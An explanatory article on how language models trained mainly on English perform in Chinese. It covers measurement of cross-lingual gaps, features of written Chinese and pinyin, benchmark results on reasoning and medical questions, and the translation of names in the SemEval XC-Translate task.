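# How language models trained mainly on English handle Chinese names and Chinese cultural requirements

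## What is a cross-lingual gap, and why study it in Chinese?

A cross-lingual gap is the difference in a language model's performance when the same task is given in English and in another language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually do somewhat better in English, and for many of them the likely reason is that most of the text they learned from was English. People also use these models in Chinese. Some of their requests have nothing to do with China, such as doing a sum, solving a logic puzzle or summarizing a chemistry paper. Others involve names of people, streets or companies, which the model has to get right in both languages. Some requests make sense only to a person who knows Chinese culture, such as a request for a pair of lines to hang beside the door at the Spring Festival.

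### How a model learns, and why the language matters

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a very large body of text. A token is often a word, a character or a piece of one. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a better prediction more likely. After enough training, the model writes fluent prose. It also picks up many facts, because they help it predict the next token. For example, a model trained on many texts about Lu Xun, the early twentieth-century writer, will tend to continue "Lu Xun's first story in vernacular Chinese was" with "Diary of a Madman".

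The model has no separate table of such facts, which is a problem because the English sentence about Lu Xun and its Chinese counterpart share almost no tokens. Even the name is a different string in each language, "Lu Xun" in one and 鲁迅 in the other. Training does link the two to some extent, since the web is full of translations and bilingual pages, and the words around 鲁迅 resemble the words around "Lu Xun". When a model uses in one language what it learned from text in another, researchers call it cross-lingual transfer. The guessing game doesn't guarantee this transfer, so a good deal depends on the training mix, meaning how much of each language and what kinds of text the training data contains. A model is called English-centred if its developer has disclosed, or researchers have inferred, that its training text is mostly English.

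*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a cross-lingual gap. Only the Hindi Wikipedia has an article on Kreeda Bharti, an organisation founded in 1992. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right founding year when asked in Hindi but often got it wrong when asked in Hebrew, so it plainly had the fact in some form. Piratla and colleagues measure the loss from whichever language the fact came from, which need not be English. Here it is Hindi, and for a fact about a Chinese county town it may well be Chinese.

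### One number, three faults

The simplest measure of a cross-lingual gap is the raw gap, which is accuracy in English minus accuracy in Chinese on the same items. In an invented example, a model gets 84 of 100 questions right in English and 71 right in careful Chinese translations of the same questions, so the raw gap is 13 percentage points. Some authors would express this as a loss of about 15% of the English score, which sounds larger but is the same result.

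Lining up the answers item by item brings out more:

| | Right in Chinese | Wrong in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 66 | 18 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 11 |

The model lost 18 items in the move to Chinese and gained 5, a net loss of 13. The 18 lost items may have different causes.

One possible fault is a weak command of Chinese in a model whose knowledge of the world is sound. For example, the model may misread 不得不, which literally means "cannot not" and in practice means "must", as a prohibition. Or it may understand the question and work out the answer, three billion, but write 三亿 (300 million).

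Another is missing knowledge. If the model never learned a fact in any language, it usually gets the question wrong in both, which leaves the gap unchanged. Many of the 11 items in the bottom corner could be of this kind. Missing knowledge adds to the gap when the Chinese question requires knowledge that the English one doesn't. For example, a question about Woodrow Wilson becomes, in Chinese, a question about 伍德罗·威尔逊, characters chosen for their sound. A model can know a lot about Wilson without knowing that these characters refer to him. A raw gap of zero also doesn't prove that a model handles Chinese well. An English-centred model that has read nothing about a local festival will fail questions about it in both languages, so its gap on those questions will be zero.

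The remaining fault is that a model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it, as with Kreeda Bharti. In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) deliberately produced this fault. They invented people with Polish names, dates of birth and death, and home towns, and trained models on these facts in English until the models had learned them. When asked about the same people in Chinese, the models answered correctly between 16% and 27% of the time. The models had learned the facts in training, and no outside text could have supplied them, so a large part of the failure must lie in retrieving them. These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the figures may not carry over to much larger systems.

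When a model gets a single Chinese question wrong, follow-up questions can often identify the fault. If the model garbles the question when translating it into English, its command of Chinese is suspect. If it can't identify the person or place the question names, it lacks that piece of knowledge. If it passes both checks and answers correctly in English but not in Chinese, the most likely problem is access to what it knows. A benchmark score over thousands of questions can't be examined this way. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effects can work in opposite directions: a question about Chinese customs may draw out more relevant knowledge when asked in Chinese, while the model's weaker Chinese lowers the score. The raw gap then shows only which effect was larger, so the paper introduces a statistical method to separate the two.

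The test can also distort the measured gap. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) lists four common causes: a translation that makes an item harder or stranger than the original, a different selection of topics, a different answer format, and the chance that a model was trained on the English version of the test. The paper also notes that if a model must both understand a Chinese passage and answer in Chinese, a bad answer could come from either step. Its own experiment changed only the language of the passage, and every model answered in English. This isolates comprehension better than most designs do, but it doesn't measure how well a model writes in Chinese, which also matters to someone who uses a chatbot in Chinese.

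### What is peculiar about written Chinese

Chinese puts no spaces between words, so readers find the boundaries from context, and sometimes the same characters can be divided in two ways. The standard example is 南京市长江大桥. It means the Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge if divided after the third character, but a mayor of Nanjing named Jiang Daqiao if divided after the second and fourth. The two readings contain different named entities, which are particular people, places, organisations or works that a text refers to by name. English marks most names with capital letters, but Chinese has no capitals. Researchers who need word boundaries generally run a separate program to find them, as in *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle the sounds of Chinese. A language model is not given these boundaries, and its tokens may match words or split a person's name.

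The meaning of a single character also changes with the characters around it, as *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) describes. For example, 马 means "horse", but it is also the surname Ma, half of the word for "immediately" (马上), and the first character of Marx (马克思).

Chinese has two written forms. Mainland China and Singapore mainly use Simplified Chinese, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use Traditional Chinese. Many characters are the same in both, and many others correspond one to one, such as 马 and 馬. But Simplified 发 stands for both 發 ("send out") and 髮 ("hair"), so a converter has to choose between them based on context. Names make conversion harder. The common word 于 ("at") normally becomes 於 in Traditional script, but the surname 于 (Yu) stays the same, so a program that replaces every 于 will misspell the surname.

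Many Chinese characters and words also sound alike. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) compares Mandarin's roughly 1,300 distinct syllables, counting tones, with the 8,105 entries in the official table of standard characters. That is an average of about six characters per syllable. Words of more than one syllable can also share a pronunciation. For example, 权利 ("rights"), 权力 ("power") and 全力 ("with full effort") are all *quánlì*. The words for "he", "she" and "it" are all pronounced *tā* but are written with different characters.

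*Quánlì* and *tā* are pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. Because pinyin drops the characters, words that sound the same are spelled the same. Full pinyin marks tones with accents over the vowels, but English-language newspapers, passports and databases nearly always omit them, which makes even more words look identical. For example, *chēzhàn* ("station") and *chēzhǎn* ("car show") both become *chezhan*. Zheng and Zhou drew up 1,000 test items, each pairing two words that have the same spelling without tone marks. In 229 of them, the two words have the same spelling even with tone marks.

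They also trained small models from scratch, some on Chinese characters and some on the same text in accented pinyin. On the pairs that accented pinyin can distinguish, the character models chose the right word 96% of the time and the pinyin models 89%. Sound-alikes explain only part of this gap, since the pinyin models also trailed by nearly 5 points when the wrong word was a random one. Still, the experiment suggests that pinyin is not a neutral way to write Chinese.

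For personal names, the loss is nearly total. "Zhang Wei" in an English news story could be 张伟, 张薇, 章威 or many other names, and no spelling rule can recover the right one, so a model has to know who the person is.

### Why Chinese is a telling case

When a language model performs poorly in most languages, the obvious explanation is that it had little text to learn from. da Silva and Eicher studied 16 languages other than English and Portuguese and found that the amount of digital text and data available for a language was the most consistent predictor of its gap. That explanation is much weaker for Chinese. MIT Sloan, describing a study that put the same questions to an American and a Chinese model, calls English and Chinese the world's two most widely spoken languages and says that both provide extensive training data.

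Plentiful text does not seem to close the gap by itself. da Silva and Eicher used Portuguese as their comparison language with plentiful text, and scored the overlap between each answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. Their five models averaged 0.456 after reading in English and 0.061 less after reading in Portuguese. Across the 16 other languages, most of which have far less text, the drop was 0.078, so most of it was already present in Portuguese. The drop was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese. Their study did not include Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues tested Chinese and 12 other languages with questions that need no knowledge of a particular country or culture. English scored higher than all 13. Its lead over Chinese was 0.44 on their scale of ability, about half the average lead of 0.79, which is what one would expect if the amount of text matters but other factors do too.

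The written record in Chinese is enormous, but it may make up only a small share of a given model's training data. A developer can leave out most of the available Chinese text, either on purpose or through filters that work better on English. A model's weakness in Chinese could therefore still come from having too little Chinese in its training data.

The other advantage of Chinese is that American models can be compared with several strong models from developers who had every reason to get the language right. Few languages besides English have such models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot and DeepSeek were replicating frontier performance while still trying to catch up with the closed American models. If a Chinese-built model does well on an item where an American one fails, the item is possible for a language model. The comparison is rough, because the two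 models differ in size, method and much else besides the amount of Chinese in their training data.

An American model is not necessarily "English-centred", since that term describes the text a model was trained on rather than where its developer is based. In *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic puzzles in English and six other languages, the model with the smallest gaps on average was Gemma 4, from Google, which advertises its work on many languages. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did better in Chinese than in English on one type of puzzle and equally well on the others. But when Lasik and colleagues taught models invented facts in English, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, from the Chinese developer Alibaba, recalled the fewest in Chinese.

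One usually can't look up a model's training mix, though that would be simpler. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their main models. Eight of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed neither the size of their training data nor its make-up by language or subject. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned a point only for size. That leaves IBM, which certainly gave its language shares, and Writer, a smaller American firm, which may have. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a company only had to list each language that makes up at least 1% of its text, give that language's share, and explain how it had identified the languages. The entry for OpenAI's o3 reads "Not disclosed". Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* cites Alibaba's statement that Qwen 3 was trained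 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but does not give the number of Chinese tokens.

Researchers fall back on indirect evidence. Some examine a model's list of tokens. A developer normally builds that list from the most frequent strings in a large sample of text, so odd Chinese phrases in it hint at the web pages the sample came from. Others use the model's performance. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and Mimno, 2025) argues that how well a model handles a language is a clue to how its developer chose the training data. This inference is reasonable, but it can become circular. If a model's poor Chinese is the only evidence that it is English-centred, then calling it English-centred does not explain the poor Chinese.

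## How far does Chinese lag behind English when no local knowledge is needed?

Models usually do only slightly worse in Chinese than in English when no local knowledge is needed, and some do no worse at all. On short culture-neutral questions, most strong models score between zero and eight percentage points lower in Chinese. On long puzzles the loss can exceed 20 points, and a few models do better in Chinese. This baseline matters for judging failures on names and customs. If a model misses 8% more questions of every kind in Chinese, some of its errors on Chinese festivals will come from that general weakness rather than from a lack of cultural knowledge.

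### Trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests common sense with 100 questions that any adult should answer within seconds. In one, the user needs to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there, but the short distance can lead models to recommend walking. The questions cover 20 kinds of trap, with five questions for each. Tang put them to Claude and GPT models in English and in Chinese translation, without worked examples, and had another language model mark the answers.

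| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 83.3% | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 73.0% | −3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 69.7% | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0% | 65.7% | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 37.0% | −2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 32.3% | −7.3 |
| Average | 66.6% | 64.0% | −2.6 |

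The models got a third of the questions wrong in English, and their error rate was less than three percentage points higher in Chinese. Tang concludes that the failures come from weak reasoning and not from the wording of the English questions. This seems right for most of the failures.

It is less clear whether the differences between models mean much. The paper's text reports ten runs per question, but its results table counts 300 answers per model, which is three runs. Three runs are enough to estimate roughly how much a score would change if Tang asked the same questions again. GPT-5.4 with thinking gave 222 right answers in English and was right all three times on 64 questions. Its other 30 right answers must have come from 15 to 30 questions that it got right only some of the time. If its Chinese answers varied as much, the standard error of the gap between its English and Chinese scores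 (the typical size of a chance error) is about 2 to 2.5 points. Its 8.3-point fall in Chinese is more than three times that. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6's 6-point rise is about three times its standard error or more, so both changes are probably real for these 100 questions.

Another 100 questions might give a different result. Suppose GPT-5.4 with thinking answered 15 questions correctly only in English and 7 only in Chinese. Its net loss in Chinese would be 8 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 17 to a gain of 1. Tang doesn't report these counts for each model, and the published scores aren't enough to narrow this range. The average change is also uncertain. Based on the spread of the eight changes, its 95% range runs from a loss of about 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and even this is too narrow because two of the models appear twice.

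Thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, raised the English scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points but lowered their Chinese scores by 5.0 and 3.3 points respectively. Two cases prove little, but GPT-5.4's drop from English to Chinese, the largest in the table, may have more to do with how it reasons at length than with how well it reads Chinese. Tang suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in Chinese than in English because Chinese phrasing may disrupt shortcuts the model had learned from English, but no experiment has tested this.

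### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

A fixed set of questions can miss a gap by being too easy or too hard. *XLGoBench* avoids this by generating puzzles at any level of difficulty. In one type, a merchant starts with a sum of money and makes a series of deals, each of which multiplies the sum by one small number and adds another. The prompt lists the deals out of order, and the model has to put them in sequence and work out the final sum. More deals make the puzzle harder. In the other types, the model has to follow keys from room to room, do the same when each key leads to one of two rooms by chance, find the shortest chain of friends between two people, or rank players from their match results.

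A program builds each prompt by filling about five sentence templates with random values. Because there are only a few templates, native speakers could check the translation of every one. Codes such as A1234 stand for people and rooms, so the test contains no proper names. The instructions on the answer format stay in English in every version, including the Chinese one, so the test may miss some of the trouble that a Chinese user would have.

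The researchers gave each model 50 puzzles per language at each of 20 levels of difficulty. They then fitted a smooth curve to the scores in each language, falling from nearly 100% on the easiest puzzles to nearly zero on the hardest. The gap is the distance between two curves at the point where they are furthest apart:

gap = f_English(c\*) − f_Chinese(c\*)

Here f is the accuracy on the fitted curve and c\* is the difficulty level at which the two accuracies differ most. The gap at c\* is a worst case, and the average loss over all levels is smaller. To estimate the margin of error, the researchers drew 300 alternative sets of scores that fitted the data and repeated the calculation for each. They call a gap significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If no gap existed, about one comparison in 20 would still meet that threshold by chance.

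The table gives the gaps between English and Chinese results in percentage points, each with its standard deviation. Positive numbers mean English did better, and an asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Puzzle | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant's deals | −2 ± 6 | 8 ± 9 | −5 ± 7 | 9 ± 6 |
| Rooms and keys | 28 ± 6\* | 20 ± 5\* | 1 ± 6 | 6 ± 6 |
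| Rooms and keys, with chance | −8 ± 5 | 11 ± 5\* | 8 ± 5 | 3 ± 6 |
| Chain of friends | 12 ± 5\* | −5 ± 8 | 5 ± 5 | −25 ± 5\* |
| Ranking players | 25 ± 6\* | 17 ± 5\* | 6 ± 5 | 2 ± 4 |

English was significantly ahead in 6 of the 20 comparisons, far more than chance would produce. All six involve the two Gemini models. Gemma 4, also from Google, had no significant gap in Chinese.

GLM-5.1's 25-point lead in Chinese on the chain of friends is the largest effect in its column. *XLGoBench* links it to Z.ai's stated emphasis on training and testing in Chinese. That is plausible, but better Chinese should also help with the other puzzles, and no such benefit appears in the scores. On the chain of friends, GLM-5.1 also did somewhat better in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu than in English, although none of these differences is significant by itself. The English version of this puzzle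 may be unusually hard for GLM-5.1. The model also tends to reason in English whatever the language of the prompt, which makes a simple advantage in Chinese harder to believe.

### Medical questions

In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 56 models, 12 languages and 9,670 medical test items. They wrote the prompts in the language of the test and ran every item five times. Most models scored lower in Chinese than in English, including those from Chinese developers. The table gives the English score, then the Chinese score, for two OpenAI models and two from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The MedNLI scores are averages of three runs, and the other scores are averages of all five.

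| Model | BioNLI | MedNLI | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.4 / 65.7 | 86.4 / 81.0 | 90.4 / 88.3 |
| o4-mini | 73.3 / 69.0 | 88.8 / 84.8 | 90.3 / 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2 / 62.6 | 83.6 / 77.7 | 89.6 / 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 / 51.4 | 84.5 / 78.1 | 89.7 / 87.6 |

GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to the minimum. Rerunning the tests changed most of these scores by less than half a point, so chance can't explain the differences. But the American model gpt-oss-20B scored higher in Chinese than in English, by about 6 points on BioNLI and about 5 on MedNLI.

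BioNLI deserves the least weight. The task is to decide whether one biomedical statement follows from another or contradicts it, so random guessing would score about 50% if the two answers were equally common. GPT-4o scored 45% in English and 39% in Chinese. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, also scored 45% in English but 72% in Chinese. A model that tends to pick one answer can score well or badly for that reason alone, and changing the language may change that tendency.

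The contrast between MedNLI and HeadQA is more informative. MedNLI, which tests what follows from a doctor's notes, was written in English. HeadQA consists of exam questions from Spain, so both its English and Chinese versions are translations. The four models scored 4 to 6 points lower in Chinese than in English on MedNLI, but only 1 to 2 points lower on HeadQA. HeadQA is easier, which leaves less room for a gap, but the contrast remains when errors are compared. GPT-5 made 39% more errors in Chinese than in English on MedNLI and 22% more on HeadQA. Yang and colleagues also found much smaller differences between well-resourced languages on the material originally in Spanish than on the material originally in English. Part of the apparent weakness in Chinese may therefore arise because the models read a translation in Chinese but the original in English. The models may also have seen the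 English items during training.

### How translation creates or hides a gap

Even a few translation errors can matter. If mistranslation makes the official answer wrong for 3 questions out of 100, a model that would otherwise get 90% right loses up to 2.7 points in Chinese, slightly more than the average fall on BrainBench. *XLGoBench* makes the same point about MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.2 points lower on MGSM in Telugu than in English, but because the test has known errors, it is unclear whether the model or the test caused the gap.

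A translation can also make a question easier. In the rental car question, a translator might render "walk over or drive" as 走过去还是开车过去, which keeps the trap. But 走过去还是把车开过去 is just as natural, and its second half literally means "take the car and drive it over", which mentions moving the car and nearly gives the answer away. A few translations like this could raise a Chinese score without any improvement in the model. Tang doesn't say who translated the questions or whether anyone checked them, so this could explain the rise of Claude Opus 4.6.

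Some questions become ambiguous in translation. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, includes a set of questions that two native English speakers wrote to be as free of local culture as possible. Gemini models translated them into more than 100 languages and dialects, and native speakers corrected the translations. One question depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it. The team found that at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both, and dropped the question from every version. In everyday Chinese, too, 化 can mean either. Dropping such questions makes the comparison fairer, but people who write in Chinese still run into this kind of ambiguity, so the test may understate their difficulties.

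*XLGoBench* provides two checks for these problems. Models solved nearly every easy puzzle in all seven languages, which would be unlikely if a template were wrong. The researchers also translated templates from the worst-performing languages back into English and found no significant change in the scores of the two Gemini models. The medical test's Chinese figures are less well supported. Claude models translated the test using a medical dictionary, and a model then critiqued and revised the drafts in further passes. Medical experts rated samples of the result, but the detailed quality check that Yang and colleagues describe covers French, German, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Chinese.

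### Newer models and tests that are too easy

On the culture-neutral part of *Global PIQA*, which has 103 questions with four options each, the best score is 100% in English, 100% in Mandarin in both Simplified and Traditional characters, and 99% in Cantonese. Different models may have achieved these scores, so they don't measure the gap between English and Chinese for any one model. They do show that the best systems, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can handle simple questions in Chinese. The test is now too easy to reveal any gap that remains for these systems.

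Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, says that the quality of the model's output varies by language. It includes results on GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, which is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Even a precise Chinese score on that exam would be an imperfect measure of the baseline, because MMLU includes questions on American law and history that still require knowledge of the United States after translation. None of the four benchmarks above covers Fable 5.1, so they can't measure its gap between Chinese and English. Measuring that gap would require culture-neutral questions hard enough for the model to get some of them wrong in English.

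## Can models carry names correctly between English and Chinese?

Models often get names wrong when translating into Chinese unless the prompt supplies the Chinese form. On a test built from difficult names, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an accepted name in 35% of its Chinese translations, compared with 43% in Japanese and 48% in Spanish. With the Chinese name in the prompt, it reached 78%. Some teams reported far lower Chinese scores on the same test, but those scores probably reflect the script the models wrote in more than their ability to translate names.

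### Sound, meaning and convention

A name can go from English into Chinese in three ways. London becomes 伦敦 (*Lúndūn*), two characters chosen for their sound. Microsoft becomes 微软, which translates "micro" and "soft". San Francisco is 旧金山, "Old Gold Mountain", an established name that dates from the gold rush and neither imitates nor translates the English. Some names mix the methods. In 星巴克 (Starbucks), the first character means "star" and the other two imitate "bucks".

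Nothing in the English name shows which method applies, so a model that hasn't learned the Chinese form can only guess. Chinese names written in English can also be converted back incorrectly. Chiang Kai-shek is 蒋介石, or Jiang Jieshi in pinyin, and "Kai-shek" follows the Cantonese pronunciation. In a scholarly book published in China in 2008, his name appeared as 常凯申 (Chang Kaishen), based on the sound of the English spelling.

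Film titles are harder still, because distributors choose them separately for each market. *The Shawshank Redemption* has three Chinese titles:

| Place | Title | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 肖申克的救赎 | Shawshank's redemption |
| Taiwan | 刺激1995 | Excitement 1995 |
| Hong Kong | 月黑高飛 | Flying high under a dark moon |

The mainland title of *The Shawshank Redemption* transliterates "Shawshank" and translates "redemption", so a model might guess it. The Taiwanese title borrows 刺激, the local title of *The Sting*, and adds a year. The Hong Kong title plays on a set phrase about dark, windy nights that suit a crime. A model can't work out the Taiwanese or Hong Kong title from the English. It also has to know which readers it is writing for. Converting the mainland title to Traditional characters changes only the last character, giving 肖申克的救贖, which is not the title used in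 Taiwan.

### From pinyin back to characters

Pinyin without tones, as used in English texts, leaves many possible characters for a name. Ignoring tones, Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, so the official character table has about 20 characters for each, or 400 possible pairs for a two-syllable given name. Many of these characters would never appear in a name, but parents do use 静, 晶, 京, 婧 and 菁, which are all spelled *Jing*. Surnames are easier because a few hundred cover most of the population, although English text often drops the dots from *Lü*, which gives 吕 the same spelling as 陆, 卢 and 鲁.

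As with Zhang Wei, a model has to know who the name refers to. Chen (2025), in *pingan-team at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, quotes a test question about the characteristics of You Sanjie (尤三姐, "Third Sister You"), a figure in the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. A reader who knows the novel can write the Chinese name immediately. A program working from the spelling would have to choose between several surnames pronounced *you*, and might mistake the first word for the English pronoun.

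Converting characters to pinyin is usually easy, but some characters are pronounced differently as surnames. The character 单 is normally *dān* ("single"), but as a surname it is *Shàn*, so the storyteller 单田芳 is Shan Tianfang, not Dan Tianfang. 仇 is *chóu* ("hatred") in ordinary use and *Qiú* as a surname, and 查 changes from *chá* ("check") to *Zhā*. A program therefore has to recognise that a character is a surname before it can spell the name correctly. Even that is not always enough, since some families with the surname 乐 pronounce it *Yuè* and others *Lè*.

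### A test built from difficult names

*Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces XC-Translate, a test of how well models translate text containing names that can't be translated word for word. It covers translation from English into ten languages, including Chinese. The names come from Wikidata, a free database that lists the names of people, places and works in many languages. The team kept an entry only if its English name differed by at least half from its French, German, Italian and Spanish names, and from literal translations of those names. *The Catcher in the Rye* qualifies, since its Italian title means "The Young Holden".

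This filter selects works and places that tend to get new names abroad, but it doesn't take the Chinese name into account, so some of the Chinese names may be easy. It also excludes anything without an English name in Wikidata, including many people and places that matter mainly to Chinese readers. A score on this test therefore doesn't estimate how often a model gets an ordinary name wrong.

Each name appears in a short English question, such as how many seasons of *Sweet Magnolias* are on Netflix. The rest of the sentence is easy, so most of the difficulty lies in the name. At least three native speakers translated each question, with the Wikidata names and relevant Wikipedia pages for reference. They also listed other names acceptable in the same sentence. Other native speakers then checked the translations.

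SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, used XC-Translate in 2025. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which had 5,181 Chinese test sentences and final entries from 25 teams. It says that GPT-4 wrote the questions and calls the Chinese translations Traditional, whereas the 2024 paper credits human annotators and calls the translations Simplified. Who wrote the questions hardly matters because they are so simple, but which script the translations use matters a great deal.

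The contest scores names with M-ETA, short for Manual Entity Translation Accuracy:

M-ETA = (1/N) × Σ I(eᵢ ∈ Eᵢ)

Here N is the number of names, eᵢ is the model's version of name i, and Eᵢ is the list of accepted versions. I equals 1 if the model's version is on the list and 0 if it isn't. People compile the lists. A program then searches the translated sentence for an accepted name, as Völker, Pfister and Hotho (2025) explain in *SALT at SemEval-2025 Task 2*.

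Suppose the list of accepted titles for *The Catcher in the Rye* contains only the Taiwanese title, 麥田捕手. A translation that uses this title scores 1. A translation scores 0 if it uses 麦田捕手, which is the same title in Simplified characters, or 麦田里的守望者, the usual title in mainland China.

A second measure, COMET, covers the whole sentence. It is a program trained to predict how human judges would rate a translation, and it compares the model's sentence with the reference translations. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

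final score = 2 × COMET × M-ETA / (COMET + M-ETA)

The final score is the harmonic mean of COMET and M-ETA, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Abubakar, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash without worked examples and got a COMET of 87.85 and an M-ETA of 8.53 in Chinese. The final score is 2 × 87.85 × 8.53 / 96.38 = 15.55, whereas the ordinary average would be 48.19. In Japanese, the same model got 91.06 and 35.10, for a final score of 50.67. With the Japanese COMET, the Chinese final score would still have been only 15.60. Almost all of the difference between the two languages' final scores therefore comes from M-ETA, which measures how accurately the model translates names.

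The example also shows why the contest needed a separate score for names. A wrong title in a fluent sentence barely lowers its COMET score. Two of the systems that had to find the names themselves scored 91.8 and 91.7 on COMET, but 77.1 and 45.3 on M-ETA.

### How Chinese compares with other languages

Several teams tested models without giving them the translated names. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, and Xu (2025) tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Deerlu at SemEval-2025 Task 2*. Further results come from Sapienza NLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*, including those of a team called Zero, which gave extra training to NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. The table shows M-ETA scores.

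| Model and team | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Thai | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Lee and colleagues | 34.9 | 42.5 | 34.7 | 21.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o, UAlberta | 39.0 | 52.4 | 48.9 | 25.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Xu | 32.4 | 31.4 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Abubakar and colleagues | 8.5 | 35.1 | 34.7 | 18.8 | 47.9 |
| NLLB-200, Zero | 8.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 13.8 | 46.5 |

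In the first three rows, Chinese scores about the same as Korean or somewhat lower, and well above Thai. Names are hard in every language here, and Chinese is not an outlier. In the last two rows, the Chinese score falls to about a quarter of the Japanese score.

Chance can't explain a gap of 27 points, though it could explain the one-point lead of Chinese over Japanese for GPT-4o-mini. With 5,181 sentences and a score near 35%, the standard error is about 0.7 points. Several questions are about the same entity, and if these succeed or fail together, the standard error rises to about 1.2 points.

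The prompt and the processing of the answers can affect the score as much as the model does. Another team on the leaderboard, silp_nlp, scored 0.12 in Chinese with GPT-4o, while the others scored 34.9 and 39.0 with the same model. silp_nlp also scored below 1 in German, a language GPT-4o handles well, so something must have gone wrong with its set-up. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how many such names GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would get right.

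### Putting the Chinese name in the prompt

The main remedy is to look the name up in a database such as Wikidata, which researchers call a multilingual knowledge graph because it also records how its entries are related. A program finds the entity's Wikidata number, fetches the entity's Chinese name and adds both the English and Chinese names to the prompt. The model then uses the Chinese name in its translation.

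Lee and colleagues measured how much looking up names improved GPT-4o's translations. In Chinese, M-ETA rose from 34.9 to 78.1 and COMET from 81.9 to 92.6. In Japanese, M-ETA rose from 42.5 to 89.5. They then had GPT-4o grade its own translations and revise them up to twice. This raised the Chinese COMET score by another point but lowered M-ETA slightly, to 77.8, so nearly all the benefit for names came from the lookup.

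As a control, Xu gave GPT-4o-mini only the English information about the entity, and it scored 33.3 in Chinese, against 32.4 with no help. When the prompt also included the Chinese name, it scored 64.6. Telling the model which entity the sentence is about therefore barely helps. The model either never learned the Chinese name or can't retrieve it. Its general command of Chinese isn't the main problem, since the sentences around the names are mostly good.

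The gain is large, but even with the right name in front of them, models still do worse in Chinese than in Japanese.

### A real weakness or the wrong script?

If a model has the right name in its prompt, a failure can't be due to not knowing the name. The next table gives M-ETA scores from the Sapienza NLP leaderboard for systems that were given the correct Wikidata ID.

| Model and team | Chinese | Japanese |
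|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RAGthoven | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Chen | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Phi-4, Chen | 80.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Max, Xu | 80.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Lunar | 68.3 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, arancini | 50.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o, Howard University | 42.2 | 85.1 |

The Japanese scores lie within about 6 points of each other, while the Chinese scores span 39 points. GPT-4o appears at both the top and the bottom. The systems must differ in something that affects Chinese scores but has little effect on Japanese ones, and the obvious candidate is the choice between Simplified and Traditional characters.

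The models Xu tested often mixed Simplified and Traditional characters even when the prompt asked for Traditional, so Xu used a program to convert their answers to Traditional. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 64.6 to 80.6, Qwen-Plus's from 73.9 to 80.5, and Qwen-Max's from 74.8 to 80.8. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 10 points to 0.3. The higher scores also show that the contest's accepted names are in Traditional characters, because the conversion would have lowered the scores if the names were in Simplified.

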